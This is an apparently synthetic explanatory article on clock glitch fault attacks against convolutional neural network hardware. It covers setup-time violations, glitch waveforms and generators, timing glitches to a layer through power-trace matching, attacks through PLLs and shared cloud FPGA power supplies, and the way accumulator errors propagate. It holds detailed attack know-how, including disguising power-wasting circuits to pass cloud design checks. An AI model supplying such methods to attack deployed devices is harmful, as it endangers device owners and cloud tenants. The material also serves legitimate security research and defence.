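# Clock glitch attacks on convolutional layers of neural networks

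## Convolution in hardware, and what a clock glitch is

A clock glitch attack makes a chip compute wrongly by disturbing the signal that times its work. This signal, the clock, switches between a low and a high voltage at a steady rate, and each time it rises, the chip's circuits move on to their next step. If one rise comes too early, some circuits have not finished the previous step, and the chip continues with unfinished values. Clock glitches are a type of fault attack, which researchers first developed against cryptographic devices, where a single faulty output can reveal a secret key. Neural networks became a target much later. According to *DeepBaR* (2024), the first proposal dates from 2017 and relied on flipped bits, and the first practical attack followed a year later, using a laser to make the device skip instructions. A fault attack on a convolutional neural network, a common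 type of image classifier, can change the label the network gives a picture. A clock glitch can do this without altering the picture or the network's stored parameters.

### What a convolutional layer computes

A convolutional layer receives a stack of two-dimensional arrays, its input channels (for a colour photograph, the red, green and blue values), and produces a new stack, the feature map. To get one output value, the layer lays a small grid of weights, the kernel, over a patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products over all kernel positions and all input channels. For output channel $o$ at position $(i,j)$, with a kernel that moves one pixel at a time, this gives

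$$y_o(i,j) = b_o + \sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{u=0}^{K-1}\sum_{v=0}^{K-1} w_{o,c}(u,v)\; x_c(i+u,\,j+v)$$

Here $x_c$ is one of the $C$ input channels, $w_{o,c}$ is the $K \times K$ grid of weights that links it to output channel $o$, and $b_o$ is a constant, the bias. Training fixes the weights and biases, so only $x$ changes during inference, when the trained network classifies new images.

In a small example with two input channels, a 2×2 kernel and a bias of 1, the patch holds 3, 1, 0, 2 in the first channel and 4, 0, 1, 5 in the second. The matching weights are 1, −1, 2, 1 and 0, 3, −2, 1. The first channel contributes 3 − 1 + 0 + 2 = 4 and the second 0 + 0 − 2 + 5 = 3, so the output value is 1 + 4 + 3 = 8. Hardware computes this by starting a running sum at 1 and performing eight multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), each of which multiplies an input by its weight and adds the product to the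 sum. The sum passes through 4, 3, 3, 5, 5, 5 and 3 before it reaches 8. In a layer of realistic size, a 3×3 kernel over 64 input channels takes 576 MACs for each output value. A feature map of 56 by 56 positions and 64 channels has 200,704 values, so the layer needs about 116 million MACs for one image.

Between convolutions, a network usually applies ReLU (the rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Pooling then shrinks the feature map, for instance by keeping only the largest value in every 2×2 block. After several rounds of these steps, the network has a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input. In classifiers, the last such layer usually gives one raw score, or logit, for each class. A fully connected layer computes the same weighted sums as a convolution whose kernel is as large as the whole input.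 Ordoñez and Yang (2024) note in *Derailed* that the compiler for AMD's Deep-learning Processing Unit (DPU), a network accelerator, converts a fully connected layer that follows a flattened feature map into a convolution.

Softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, using the formula $\exp(y_i)/\sum_k \exp(y_k)$. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order of the classes does not change, so a device that only outputs a label can skip softmax and take the argmax, the position of the largest logit. *Precision Strike* (Malik, Aydin and Aysu, 2025) describes this as a common choice when hardware resources are limited.

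Training usually works with fractional numbers, but small devices tend to store weights and intermediate values as 8-bit integers, from −128 to 127. The conversion, called quantization, divides each number by a scale and rounds the result. With a scale of 0.05, a weight of 0.62 becomes the integer 12, which stands for 0.60. The product of two such integers fits into 16 bits, but a sum of 576 products can need 25, so the hardware keeps the running sum in a wider format and rescales and clips it to 8 bits only at the end. An error in the running sum can therefore be very large, but the value passed to the next layer always stays between −128 and 127.

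### A loop of instructions or an array of multipliers

A microcontroller, the small self-contained processor found in sensors and household devices, runs a convolution as a set of nested loops. Its instructions load a weight and an input value, multiply them, add the product to the running sum, increase a counter, and jump back until the counter reaches its limit. A fault can affect the counter or the jump as well as the arithmetic. The chip tested in *Clock Glitch Fault Attacks on Deep Neural Networks and Their Countermeasures* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) ran at 7.37 million clock cycles per second. At that speed, the 116 million MACs of the layer above would take almost 16 seconds even at one MAC per cycle, so microcontroller experiments use small networks.

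Tajik and Ganji (2020), in *Artificial Neural Networks and Fault Injection Attacks*, distinguish accelerators from ordinary processors by their parallel data processing and low-precision arithmetic. Many experimental accelerators are circuits on an FPGA, a chip that its user can rewire by loading a new configuration. An FPGA contains hundreds or thousands of DSP slices, which are hard-wired blocks for multiplying and adding. The DPU performs up to 4,096 operations per clock cycle. Ordoñez and Yang ran its DSP slices at 500 MHz, or 2 nanoseconds per cycle, and a complete inference of ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer classifier, took about 8.5 milliseconds.

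### Registers and the setup condition

Microcontrollers and accelerators are both built from registers with logic between them. A register is a row of flip-flops, each of which stores one bit. On every rising edge of the clock, a flip-flop copies the bit at its input and holds it until the next rising edge. *A Symbolic Execution Framework for Symbolic Timing Analysis of Digital Integrated Circuits* (2026) describes the smallest case, two flip-flops with logic between them. The first keeps the logic's input steady for one clock period, and the second captures the result. The logic, which may be a multiplier, an adder or a comparator, has to finish within that period.

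It has slightly less than the full period. New data takes a moment to appear at the output of the first register, and it must be stable at the input of the second for a short while before the edge. *Practical Timing Closure in FPGA and ASIC Designs* (2025) defines this minimum as the setup time. The condition for correct operation, which *Do Not Trust Power Management* (2024) gives in a rearranged form, is

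$$T_{\text{clock}} \;\geq\; t_{\text{register}} + t_{\text{logic}} + t_{\text{setup}}$$

where $t_{\text{logic}}$ is the delay along the critical path, the slowest route through the logic. (Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, an introductory survey of fault injection, add a term for clock edges that reach the two registers at slightly different moments.)

If the register delay is 0.3 ns, the logic delay is 1.4 ns and the setup time is 0.1 ns, the clock cycle must last at least 1.8 ns. A 2 ns cycle leaves 0.2 ns to spare. If one edge arrives after only 1.5 ns, the logic has 1.5 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.1 ns instead of the 1.4 ns it needs, so the second register captures its input before the logic has settled. Engineers call this a timing violation.

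The captured number may be wrong in only some bits, or not wrong at all. Bits with a route shorter than 1.1 ns have already arrived, and a late bit does no harm if its new value equals the old one. The damage therefore depends on the numbers passing through the logic during that cycle, so the same early edge can corrupt one product but not another. The result is also partly random. If an input changes right at the edge, a flip-flop can hang briefly between 0 and 1, a state that Liu and colleagues compare to a ball balanced on top of a hill, and nobody can predict which value it will settle on.

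Data must also stay unchanged for a short hold time after the clock edge. *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor with End-to-End Design Automation* (He, Su and Yang, 2025) counts a violation of either the setup or the hold requirement as a timing fault. A clock edge that comes too early can violate the setup requirement.

### The glitch and its outcomes

A clock glitch is a brief irregularity in a clock signal, usually an edge that comes too early. He and colleagues sort the possible waveforms into twelve types in four groups: extra pulses, missing pulses, a changed ratio of high to low time, and a shifted phase. They add that a single irregularity may not amount to an attack by itself. A missing pulse, for example, gives the logic more time to settle.

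Two quantities usually describe a glitch. The glitch offset is the delay between a reference event, such as the start of inference, and the glitch. The glitch width is how long the altered clock lasts; Ordoñez and Yang used widths from 4 ns, or two cycles of their DSP clock, up to 2 microseconds, or a thousand cycles. Work on microcontrollers often uses the same words differently. Lee and colleagues, and Alkema (2024) in *Evaluating the robustness of neural networks in the presence of fault injection*, use "offset" for the position of the glitch inside a single clock cycle and call the delay from the reference event "ext_offset". In Alkema's thesis, the width is the length of one extra pulse. Comparing numbers from the two literatures therefore requires checking which convention applies.

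When Lee and colleagues glitched their board, it could classify the image as usual, misclassify it, or malfunction. Gambra, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Glitch Attacks in Clock Signal Data*, found the same outcomes with voltage glitches on a similar microcontroller. The wrong results came from settings between those too mild to have an effect and those that restarted the chip, and even these intermediate settings caused faults only some of the time. Clock glitches probably have a similar intermediate range, since both methods cause faults by disrupting timing.

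When a glitch has "no effect" on a neural network, either it left every value intact, or it corrupted some values but the later layers absorbed the error and the prediction did not change. The second case is called masking, and someone who sees only the predicted labels cannot tell it from the first.

*An In-depth and Black-box characterization of the effects of Clock Glitches* (Balasch, Gierlichs and Verbauwhede, 2011) separates the means of inducing a fault (a clock glitch, a laser) from the fault model, which describes the effect (a flipped bit, a randomized word, an instruction skip). In an instruction skip, the processor behaves as if it had not executed one instruction. The same early clock edge might cause a skip on a microcontroller and a wrong multiplication result in an accelerator.

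### Other ways of causing a fault

The setup condition also explains voltage glitches, the attack most similar to clock glitches. A drop in supply voltage makes transistors switch more slowly, so $t_{\text{logic}}$ grows while the clock period stays the same, and the inequality fails. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which clock and voltage glitches produced identical faults, and treat the two methods as functionally equivalent. The table compares the alternatives and includes their estimates of equipment prices.

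| Method | What it disturbs | What goes wrong | Equipment, per Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock glitch | The moment at which registers capture data | Results still in computation | $50 to $600 |
| Voltage glitch | The speed of the logic, across the chip | Results still in computation | $50 to $600 |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage in one region of the chip | Late results, or a flip-flop that samples wrongly | $4,000 to over $10,000 |
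| Laser | Individual transistors | Single bits, in memory or in registers | $500 to over $50,000 |
| Rowhammer | Charge in memory cells beside a row that a program reads repeatedly | Stored data, such as weights | None listed |
| Adversarial input | The image | Nothing in the hardware | Not covered |

The prices are only a rough guide, since an appendix to the same survey lists a ten-dollar electromagnetic set-up that can skip instructions on one family of microcontrollers. The survey's success rates are more doubtful. It gives 1.4 per cent for clock and voltage glitching together and about 100 per cent for lasers, but the 1.4 per cent comes from Gambra and colleagues, who swept a wide range of settings and injected only voltage glitches. Elsewhere the survey reports that precisely timed clock glitches reproduce with full reliability, but that describes repeating a setting known to work,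 not searching through untried ones.

Published assessments differ on whether clock glitching is easier to use than voltage glitching. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) rates clock glitching as harder to deploy, because the attacker needs access to the clock distribution network, but more predictable once that access exists. Lee and colleagues call it easier, since the power supply stays stable and synchronization is simpler. These assessments can both be right, because chips get their clocks in different ways. An attacker can replace a clock signal that arrives through an external pin, but may have no such point of entry if the chip generates its clock internally. Lee and colleagues also describe laser attacks as relatively inaccurate, but Liu and colleagues cite contrary evidence from experiments that flipped individual bits on chips with features as small as 45 nanometres.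 Both papers mention a real practical obstacle to accurate laser attacks, which is that the attacker must open the chip's package.

How long a fault lasts matters as much as where it occurs. Rowhammer can disturb neighbouring memory rows with as few as 139,000 reads of one row, and a weight it alters stays wrong for every later image until the device reloads the weights. Electromagnetic pulses can also leave lasting damage. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), a study of a plug-in accelerator, reports that 18 to 31 per cent of single pulses at the most sensitive spots caused silent misclassification. The wrong results persisted over many later inferences, presumably because the pulse had changed something the stick keeps between images. A clock glitch that corrupts only a running sum affects just the inference in progress, and the next image starts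 from correct weights.

Adversarial inputs differ from all of these because the attacker changes the image, often by amounts too small to notice, and the hardware processes it correctly. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the attack. After a clock glitch, by contrast, running the same image again would normally give the correct label.

### What the attacker knows and can reach

A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker knows neither and works from what can be observed outside the model, such as its outputs. "Gray-box" sometimes refers to partial knowledge, typically of the architecture alone. In the comparison by Ordoñez and Yang, a Rowhammer attack that reduced a network to random guessing by flipping between 3 and 24 bits was white-box, because the attacker had to search the weights for the bits that matter most. Random undervolting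 of an FPGA's memory needed no such knowledge and reduced accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Clock glitching doesn't require knowledge of the weights either, and Ordoñez and Yang classify their own attack as black-box.

The label refers only to the model. Their attacker can set the offset and width of the glitch, detect when an inference starts and read the network's outputs. In the experiment, the glitching circuit was on the same FPGA as the DPU, and the DPU supplied the starting signal. Lee and colleagues object that an attacker in the field cannot rely on the target for such a signal, and they instead identify the right moment from the chip's power consumption.

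Tajik and Ganji distinguish attackers who hold the device, such as the owner of a phone or car, from those who can only send inputs and run code on shared cloud hardware. Routes to the clock, according to He and colleagues, include an external pin, software or firmware that controls the clock generator, physical interference, and a malicious circuit hidden in the chip. Attacks by one cloud customer on another mostly go through the power supply, which customers on the same FPGA share even when their circuits have no direct connection. *DeepStrike* (2021) reports one such remote attack, which lowered the accuracy of a small digit classifier on an FPGA development board that stood in for the cloud. In *PWNN* (2026), Xu, Meschkov and colleagues use a power-wasting neural network to cause faults remotely. Remote attacks can also target the clock, and Tajik and Ganji mention one that changes a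 processor's clock frequency from software. They add that researchers had shown most such attacks on ordinary processors and had not yet tried them on graphics processors. To cause a glitch of a few nanoseconds at a chosen moment, an attacker generally has to hold the device or control a circuit inside it.

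## Producing a glitch and timing it to a layer

To corrupt a chosen layer, an attacker has to shorten a clock cycle while the chip is computing that layer. The attacker needs a circuit that produces the abnormal clock and a way to tell how far the inference has progressed. Researchers often make the attack easier by building the glitch circuit or a timing signal into the device they test, so each result has to be judged together with its set-up.

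### Abnormal clock waveforms

He and colleagues compiled their list of twelve waveforms to design a sensor that detects them all. The effect of a waveform depends mainly on the time between consecutive rising edges. The table gives this time for a clock that normally rises every 2 ns, with irregularities of 0.5 ns. The duty cycle is the share of each period for which the clock is high.

| Class | Variants | Time between rising edges |
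|---|---|---|
| Added pulse | A short pulse while the clock is low, or a short dip while it is high | One 2 ns interval splits in two, for example into 1.5 and 0.5 ns |
| Skipped cycle | A missing high phase or a missing low phase | One interval of 4 ns |
| Changed duty cycle | A high or low phase that grows at the expense of its neighbour | 1.5 then 2.5 ns, or 2.5 then 1.5 ns; no change if only the falling edge moves |
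| Shifted phase | All later edges come earlier, or all come later | A single interval of 1.5 or 2.5 ns, then 2 ns again |

A late clock edge can also cause a setup violation one cycle later, because it shortens that cycle if the next edge arrives on schedule. If all later edges shift back too, the logic only gets more time, as it does with a skipped cycle. He et al. instead associate backward shifts with hold violations. A hold violation requires the late edge to reach the receiving register later than the register that feeds it, so the glitch has to affect parts of the chip unequally. He et al. expect real glitches to combine several of the basic waveforms, spread over time and over different parts of the chip.

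### Switching between two clocks

Ordoñez and Yang shifted the clock's phase and then shifted it back. They used a KV260, an AMD development board whose main chip combines a four-core Arm processor with an FPGA that has 1,200 DSP slices. The processor sent the network and the images to the DPU, read back the predictions, and set the offset and width of the glitch. When an inference began, the DPU's trigger signal started a counter in the glitch circuit, which was on the same FPGA. When the counter reached the offset, a multiplexer (a switch that passes on one of two inputs) connected the DSP slices to a second clock, then switched them back at the end of the set width. The DPU's control unit runs at half the frequency of the DSP slices and apparently kept its regular clock, which may be why the inferences finished with wrong numbers instead of crashing.

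Both clocks ran at 500 MHz, but the second lagged the first by 270 degrees, or three quarters of a period. The first clock rises at 0, 2 and 4 ns and so on, the second at 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5 ns. If the multiplexer switches shortly after the edge at 0, the next edge arrives after

$$T_{\text{short}} = \frac{270^\circ}{360^\circ} \times 2\ \text{ns} = 1.5\ \text{ns}$$

This short interval would violate timing in the previous section's example, where register, logic and setup together needed 1.8 ns. After it, the edges of the second clock are the normal 2 ns apart, and the arithmetic is correct again. A 2-microsecond-wide glitch therefore does not cause a thousand faulty cycles.

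More errors can appear when the multiplexer switches back. Each edge of the first clock comes only 0.5 ns after an edge of the second. If the multiplexer switches back within that half nanosecond, its output falls and then rises again with the first clock, so two rising edges are 0.5 ns apart. Switching back at other moments gives intervals of 1 to 1.5 ns, or a harmless 2.5 ns. These intervals assume that the multiplexer passes on the selected clock without delay.

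Ordoñez and Yang do not derive these intervals, but they expected errors both when the clock switches and when it switches back, and their measurements agree. With a glitch 4 ns wide, the wrong predictions clustered around one group of classes. With a glitch 2 microseconds wide, they formed two groups, because the DPU computes the class scores in order and had moved on to other classes by the time the clock switched back. Widening the glitch beyond 20 ns made little difference to the attack's success, as expected if the cycles between the two switches run without errors.

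Microcontroller experiments tend to use a separate instrument to produce the glitch. Lee and colleagues used the ChipWhisperer-Husky, a commercial tool for hardware security tests, which forms a glitch of adjustable position and width from phase-shifted copies of the target's clock. It divides each clock cycle into 4,592 steps. At 7.37 MHz, a cycle lasts 136 ns and a step about 30 ps, which is much finer than the fixed quarter-period shift on the KV260. *An on-chip glitchy-clock generator for testing fault injection attacks* describes an early generator inside an FPGA, built for testing cryptographic circuits, that made experiments reproducible without a pulse generator or a variable power supply.

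### Precise and fuzzy glitches

A precise glitch has the same waveform every time, but the attacker has to find settings that work, and trying every combination can take too long on a chip that nobody has analysed. *Fuzzy-Glitch* (Obermaier, Specht and Sigl, 2017) uses a random waveform instead. Its circuit contains two ring oscillators, which are loops of an odd number of inverters. Such a loop has no stable state, so its output keeps flipping, at a rate that depends on the loop's length. The two oscillators had three and five inverters and ran at 82 and 42 MHz respectively. An XOR gate, whose output changes whenever either input changes, combined their signals into an irregular burst of edges. Each burst is different because the oscillators run freely and drift against each other.

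The target was a small Arm microcontroller with an 8 MHz clock. It ran an endless loop that added one to a register ten times and checked that the result was ten. The team counted a glitch as successful if the processor left the loop and ran the code after it. They tried 40 burst durations between 20 and 800 ns, 800 times each. Between 180 and 310 ns, or roughly one and a half to two and a half regular clock cycles, about 75 per cent of the attempts succeeded. The shortest bursts had no effect about 80 per cent of the time. Longer bursts crashed the chip more often, rising from 12 per cent of attempts at 300 ns to 45 per cent at around 800 ns.

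These rates are high partly because the test was easy. The processor was always executing the code of interest, so the attack needed no timing, and many different errors counted as success. Obermaier and colleagues saw missed additions, repeated additions, failed comparisons and branches that the processor did not take. This variety is a drawback for an attack that must skip one particular instruction. It might matter less in a convolution, which consists of many similar MACs, if the attacker only wants some of the values to be wrong. However, Obermaier and colleagues did not test a neural network, and even a fuzzy glitch has to occur while the right layer is running.

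### Finding the right moment

Ordoñez and Yang located the most sensitive part of each network by injecting a single 4 ns glitch, moving its offset in steps from the beginning of the inference to the end, and measuring the accuracy on 300 images at each step. The search took thousands of runs and required an accelerator that takes the same time for every image, as well as a reliable signal marking the start of inference. Target layers can be short. By their measurements, the final fully connected layer of ResNet50 began 8.485 ms into the inference and lasted about 37 microseconds, less than half a per cent of the total.

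The simplest starting signal comes from the target itself, as on the KV260. On a microcontroller, researchers can add an instruction that raises the voltage on an output pin just before the layer they want to hit. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues did this in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) for a convolution routine they attacked with electromagnetic pulses and voltage glitches. With the signal, they found a suitable offset faster and confirmed that the faults hit the intended operation.

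Lee and colleagues do without such a signal and use power consumption, which changes with the instructions a processor executes. The attacker first records the power trace of an inference and cuts out a short stretch as a reference. During the attack, a circuit compares the incoming trace with this reference at every time shift $k$, using the sum of absolute differences (SAD):

$$\text{SAD}(k) = \sum_{m=1}^{N} \left| g(m) - h(m+k) \right|$$

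Here $g$ is the reference, with $N$ samples, and $h$ is the incoming trace. The sum is zero for a perfect match. Noise prevents a perfect match in practice, so the circuit reports a match as soon as the sum is at or below a threshold.

Suppose the reference is 2, 7, 4, 1 and the incoming samples are 3, 3, 2, 6, 4, 1. Without a shift, the reference is compared with 3, 3, 2, 6, and the absolute differences add up to 1 + 4 + 2 + 5 = 12. A shift of one sample gives 11. A shift of two compares the reference with 2, 6, 4, 1 and gives 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. With a threshold of 2, only the last position counts as a match. The glitch follows the match after a fixed delay. Because the circuit can recognise the pattern only once its last sample has arrived, the reference has to come from just before the operation under attack.

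Fukuda, Yoshida and Fujino (2022) had already used SAD to time clock glitches on an 8-bit microcontroller in *Fault Injection Attacks Utilizing Waveform Pattern Matching against Neural Networks*, and Lee and colleagues applied it to a 32-bit one. *Practical Fault Attacks on DNN Model Using Slope-based SAD Pattern Matching*, by An and colleagues, presents a later variant that reduces the weight of some sample differences and, as its title indicates, accounts for the slope of the waveform. All three teams targeted the functions that turn the final scores into probabilities. Timing a glitch to a convolutional layer this way might be harder, because a convolution repeats the same short loop thousands of times. Its power trace repeats too, so a short reference could match in many places. The transition between layers would probably make a better reference.

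Matching close to the target also helps with unstable clocks. A chip that generates its own clock may run slightly faster or slower from one moment to the next, and the resulting timing error grows with the delay. If the clock were off by 1 per cent, an event 8.5 ms after the start of the inference would move by 85 microseconds, more than twice the length of ResNet50's last layer. *Synchronization Method for SCA and Fault Attacks* (Skorobogatov, 2011) avoids this problem by feeding a periodic signal into the power supply line, which locks the chip's internal oscillator to the signal. The paper demonstrates the method on a secure microcontroller and a secure FPGA.

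SAD is more realistic than an added trigger, but the attacker still needs a probe on the power supply and a reference trace, which in practice means time alone with the device or a copy of it. Hommes and colleagues, who left SAD to future work, argue that attacks without a trigger are harder but still feasible. This seems fair for microcontrollers, since both Fukuda and colleagues and Lee and colleagues have carried out such attacks on them.

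### Access to the clock

An external clock pin does not always give direct access to the clock that drives the logic. Many chips derive their internal clock from the external one with a phase-locked loop (PLL), a circuit that adjusts its own oscillator to follow an incoming signal. A PLL responds over many cycles, so a single early edge on the pin has little effect on the internal clock. According to an undated blog post by Sanfèlix, most high-end smart cards use their own on-die clocks, and the higher clock speeds of embedded systems make glitching harder because the attacker has to inject even faster cycles.

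A PLL does not fully protect a chip from clock glitches. *Peak clock* reports successful faults on two Arm microcontrollers that derived their system clocks from an external signal through a PLL. Manipulating the external signal was more difficult than on a chip without a PLL, but it still allowed an attack on an encryption algorithm. *Sneaky Glitch* describes a generator designed to attack the PLL in AMD's FPGAs. Both papers concern cryptography. An attack on a neural network through a PLL would also have to time the fault to the right layer.

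Experimenters can avoid the problem by choosing a convenient target. Obermaier and colleagues supplied the clock from outside and left the PLL switched off. Even at that speed, their FPGA board could not drive the fuzzy signal properly, and the edges reached the microcontroller badly distorted. Shifting a 500 MHz clock by half a nanosecond through an external pin would be much harder. Ordoñez and Yang did not need an external pin because their two clocks and the multiplexer were on the same chip as the DPU.

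Hommes and colleagues criticise the FPGA studies because, in their view, the studies assume the worst case for the defender, an attacker who has access to the hardware design and can modify the internal clock. They apply this criticism to both the DPU attack and the work of Malik and colleagues, who glitched the final comparison of class scores in an FPGA accelerator.

The objection is right about the KV260 experiment. Ordoñez and Yang assume an attacker who reaches the accelerator through an interface or shared resources, but their circuit sits directly in the path of the accelerator's clock. Someone who prepares the FPGA's configuration, such as a dishonest supplier of a circuit block, could put it there, but an ordinary user of the finished device could not. Ordoñez and Yang say their method works with any technique that causes timing violations, which is plausible, but they tested only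 the built-in circuit. Their experiment is good evidence of what an early clock edge does to an accelerator, but weak evidence that an outsider could produce one.

Hommes and colleagues describe their set-up as more practical because it does not need glitches accurate to a single clock cycle. But it is also demanding, since it requires added trigger signals and an attacker who has tampered with the network before deployment so that it responds to the fault in a prepared way.

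Breier and Hou (2022), in *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks Really*, conclude that fault injection is possible on most commonly used architectures from Arm, Intel and AMD. They review voltage glitches, electromagnetic pulses, lasers and Rowhammer as well as clock glitches, so a chip with an inaccessible clock may still be vulnerable to another method.

### Faults through a shared power supply

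An attacker who cannot touch the clock may be able to slow down the logic instead, through the power distribution network that customers on the same cloud FPGA share. When many gates in one customer's region switch at once, the voltage can fall in the other regions. Xu and colleagues describe the drop as

$$V_{\text{drop}} = I_{\text{static}}\,R + L\,\frac{di}{dt}$$

where $R$ and $L$ are the resistance and inductance of the network and $I_{\text{static}}$ is the average current. The second term grows with the speed at which the current changes. It has become the more important one as transistors have shrunk, so sudden bursts of activity do more damage than steady consumption.

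The logic's delay is roughly proportional to $1/(V_{DD} - V_{\text{drop}})$, where $V_{DD}$ is the normal supply voltage. In the earlier example, the logic took 1.4 ns and had at most 1.6 ns available in a 2 ns cycle. A voltage drop of 12.5 per cent would lengthen 1.4 ns to 1.6 ns, and any larger drop would cause a timing violation even though every clock edge arrived on time. A drop is harder to confine to one cycle than a clock glitch, because the voltage falls quickly when many ring oscillators start together but recovers more slowly. A severe drop can crash the entire FPGA.

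Ring oscillators are the classic circuit for wasting power in this way, but they are conspicuous. Amazon, for example, checks customers' designs for them before loading anything onto its cloud FPGAs. Xu and colleagues therefore built a power-wasting circuit that looks like an ordinary neural network accelerator. It is a single-layer network whose weights and activations can only be +1 or −1, so simple logic gates and a tree of adders replace the multipliers. They trained the weights together with two input images, and in place of a useful task they minimised

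$$\mathcal{L} = -\lVert a_1 - a_2 \rVert_1 - \lVert p_1 - p_2 \rVert_1$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the outputs of the gates for the two images and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the intermediate sums in the adder tree. The lower this value, the more bits change when the circuit switches from one image to the other. Alternating between the two images then causes large swings in current, but random images cause only moderate ones. The design passed the standard design-rule checks of AMD's software.

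The victim was a circuit on the same FPGA running AES-128, a standard encryption algorithm. On a ZCU104 development board, one copy of the power-wasting network corrupted an average of 2.8 per cent of encryptions, five copies 65.2 per cent and eight copies 99.5 per cent. With a single copy, the rate ranged from 0.008 to 9.7 per cent depending on its position, and copies near the victim worked best. But faults precise enough to help recover the key peaked at an average of 11.8 per cent with five copies and fell to 1.1 per cent with eight, because the disturbance became too strong and too poorly synchronized.

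Xu and colleagues did not attack an image classifier, though *DeepStrike* had already shown that faults through the power network can affect one. They also used development boards and placed attacker and victim themselves, so the results do not show how easily a paying customer could get a region close to a chosen victim. They claim that cloud providers could not practically detect such networks, but their tests covered the design-rule checks and not the scanners that search finished configurations for malicious circuits.

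Timing is another difficulty. The attacker in their scenario can request encryptions at will and adjust the delay after a few trial faults. An attacker targeting somebody else's image classifier would have to submit images or find another way to detect when an inference starts. Ordoñez and Yang suggest monitoring the accelerator's power consumption, and on a shared FPGA, the power network that carries the attack might also reveal the victim's activity.

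Where software controls the supply voltage, the attacker may not need a power-wasting circuit. Ordoñez and Yang cite an attack on Nvidia graphics processors in which commands from the main processor set the voltage too low, and inference accuracy fell by around 70 per cent. That attacker needed full knowledge of the network to choose the most sensitive targets.

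## How a shortened clock cycle corrupts convolution arithmetic in an accelerator

An early clock edge reaches all the DSP slices of an accelerator at almost the same moment, but the damage to each result depends on which additions are in progress and how long each one takes. Most of the evidence comes from engineers who lowered the supply voltage to save energy, or raised the clock frequency, and observed which bits went wrong first. Both changes cause the same kind of fault as a clock glitch because they make the clock period too short for the logic, but they affect every cycle, while a glitch may shorten only one or two.

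### One multiply-accumulate operation, step by step

An accelerator typically divides a MAC into stages with registers between them. First, two registers load a weight and an input value. The multiplier then forms the product, which another register captures. Finally, an adder adds the product to the running sum, and the accumulator, the register that holds this sum, captures the new total. The stages work in parallel, so the multiplier forms the next product while the adder adds the current one.

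An early clock edge cuts every pipeline stage short. The accumulator may capture an unfinished sum, and the product register may capture an unfinished product, which enters the sum one cycle later. An unfinished sum can cause a larger error because the accumulator is wider. The product of two 8-bit numbers occupies 16 bits, so a wrong product changes the sum by less than 65,536, but a 24-bit accumulator, a common width, can be wrong by several million.

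Xilinx (2016) describes how one DSP slice on its FPGAs can perform two 8-bit multiply-accumulate operations at once if both use the same weight. An early clock edge at such a slice could therefore corrupt the running sums for two outputs.

Other accelerators arrange their MAC units in a systolic array, a grid in which neighbouring units pass data to each other on every cycle. *FATE* (2018) describes a design that first loads one weight into each unit. The input values then flow from left to right while the partial sums move down the columns, and each unit adds its product to the sum. Another common design keeps each partial sum in one unit and moves the weights and inputs through the grid.

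A shortened clock cycle seems less likely to corrupt the movement of operands than the arithmetic. Maras, Chaidos and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization*, analysed the layout of a 32 × 32 systolic array for a 2-nanometre manufacturing process. The slowest paths were in the adders that update the running sums, while the connections between neighbouring units had much more time to spare. This helps the defender, because in an array that holds its weights in place, a wrong weight could affect every partial sum that passes through its unit until the array loads new weights. Operand movement could be more vulnerable on an FPGA, where signals between DSP slices travel through configurable wiring, which is slower than fixed wiring.

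A wrong running sum also lasts longer than the glitch. If the accumulator captures a value that is wrong by $e$ at step $k$, all later steps add correct products to the wrong total:

$$s'_k = s_k + e \quad\Rightarrow\quad s'_n = s_n + e \quad \text{for every later step } n$$

The small convolution in the first section had running sums of 4, 3, 3, 5, 5, 5, 3 and 8. If the fourth capture gives 69 instead of 5, the sums continue with 69, 69, 67 and 72. The final value is 64 too high, the same as the original error, although the last four MACs were correct. In an array that passes partial sums from unit to unit, the error moves with the sum. The accelerator clears the accumulator before starting the next output, but by then it has written the wrong value to the feature map.

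### Carries and the sign of the running sum

Binary addition works from right to left, like addition on paper, and a carry from one column can change the next. The lowest bit of the result is ready almost immediately, but the highest bit may not be correct until a carry from the lowest column has passed through all the others.

The longest carries often occur near zero, because of how hardware represents negative numbers. In a 24-bit accumulator, −1 is a row of 24 ones. Adding 1 produces a carry in the lowest column, which turns that bit into a zero and moves on to the next column, until all 24 bits are zero. Suppose the clock edge arrives when the carry has passed only 16 columns. The accumulator then captures 16 zeros with eight ones still in front of them, which stands for −65,536. The correct answer is 0. By contrast, 8 + 4 needs no carry at all, so the same early edge would probably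 capture the correct 12. (This example assumes the simplest type of adder. Faster ones take shortcuts, but their upper bits still depend on more logic than their lower bits.)

To add a 16-bit product to a 24-bit sum, the hardware fills the eight extra upper bits with copies of the product's sign bit, a step called sign extension. Even a small negative product, such as −3, therefore has ones in all eight of those bits.

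The order of the weights therefore affects how often the upper bits have to change. Zhang, Li and colleagues illustrate this in *READ*, an extended abstract for the DATE 2023 conference on chip design, with the products −3, 4, −10 and 21. Adding them in this order takes the running sum from 0 to −3, 1, −9 and 12, so its sign flips four times. In the order 21, 4, −3, −10, the sum goes from 0 to 21, 25, 22 and 12 and never becomes negative. Both orders give 12, but the second avoids the additions most likely to finish late.

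The full paper, also called *READ*, by Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2023), tests the idea in simulation on a systolic array with 16 rows and 4 columns, 8-bit inputs and weights, and 24-bit sums. The team slowed the simulated transistors to represent ten years of ageing and a 5 per cent fluctuation in voltage and temperature. Across convolutional layers, the rate of timing errors closely followed the rate of sign flips.

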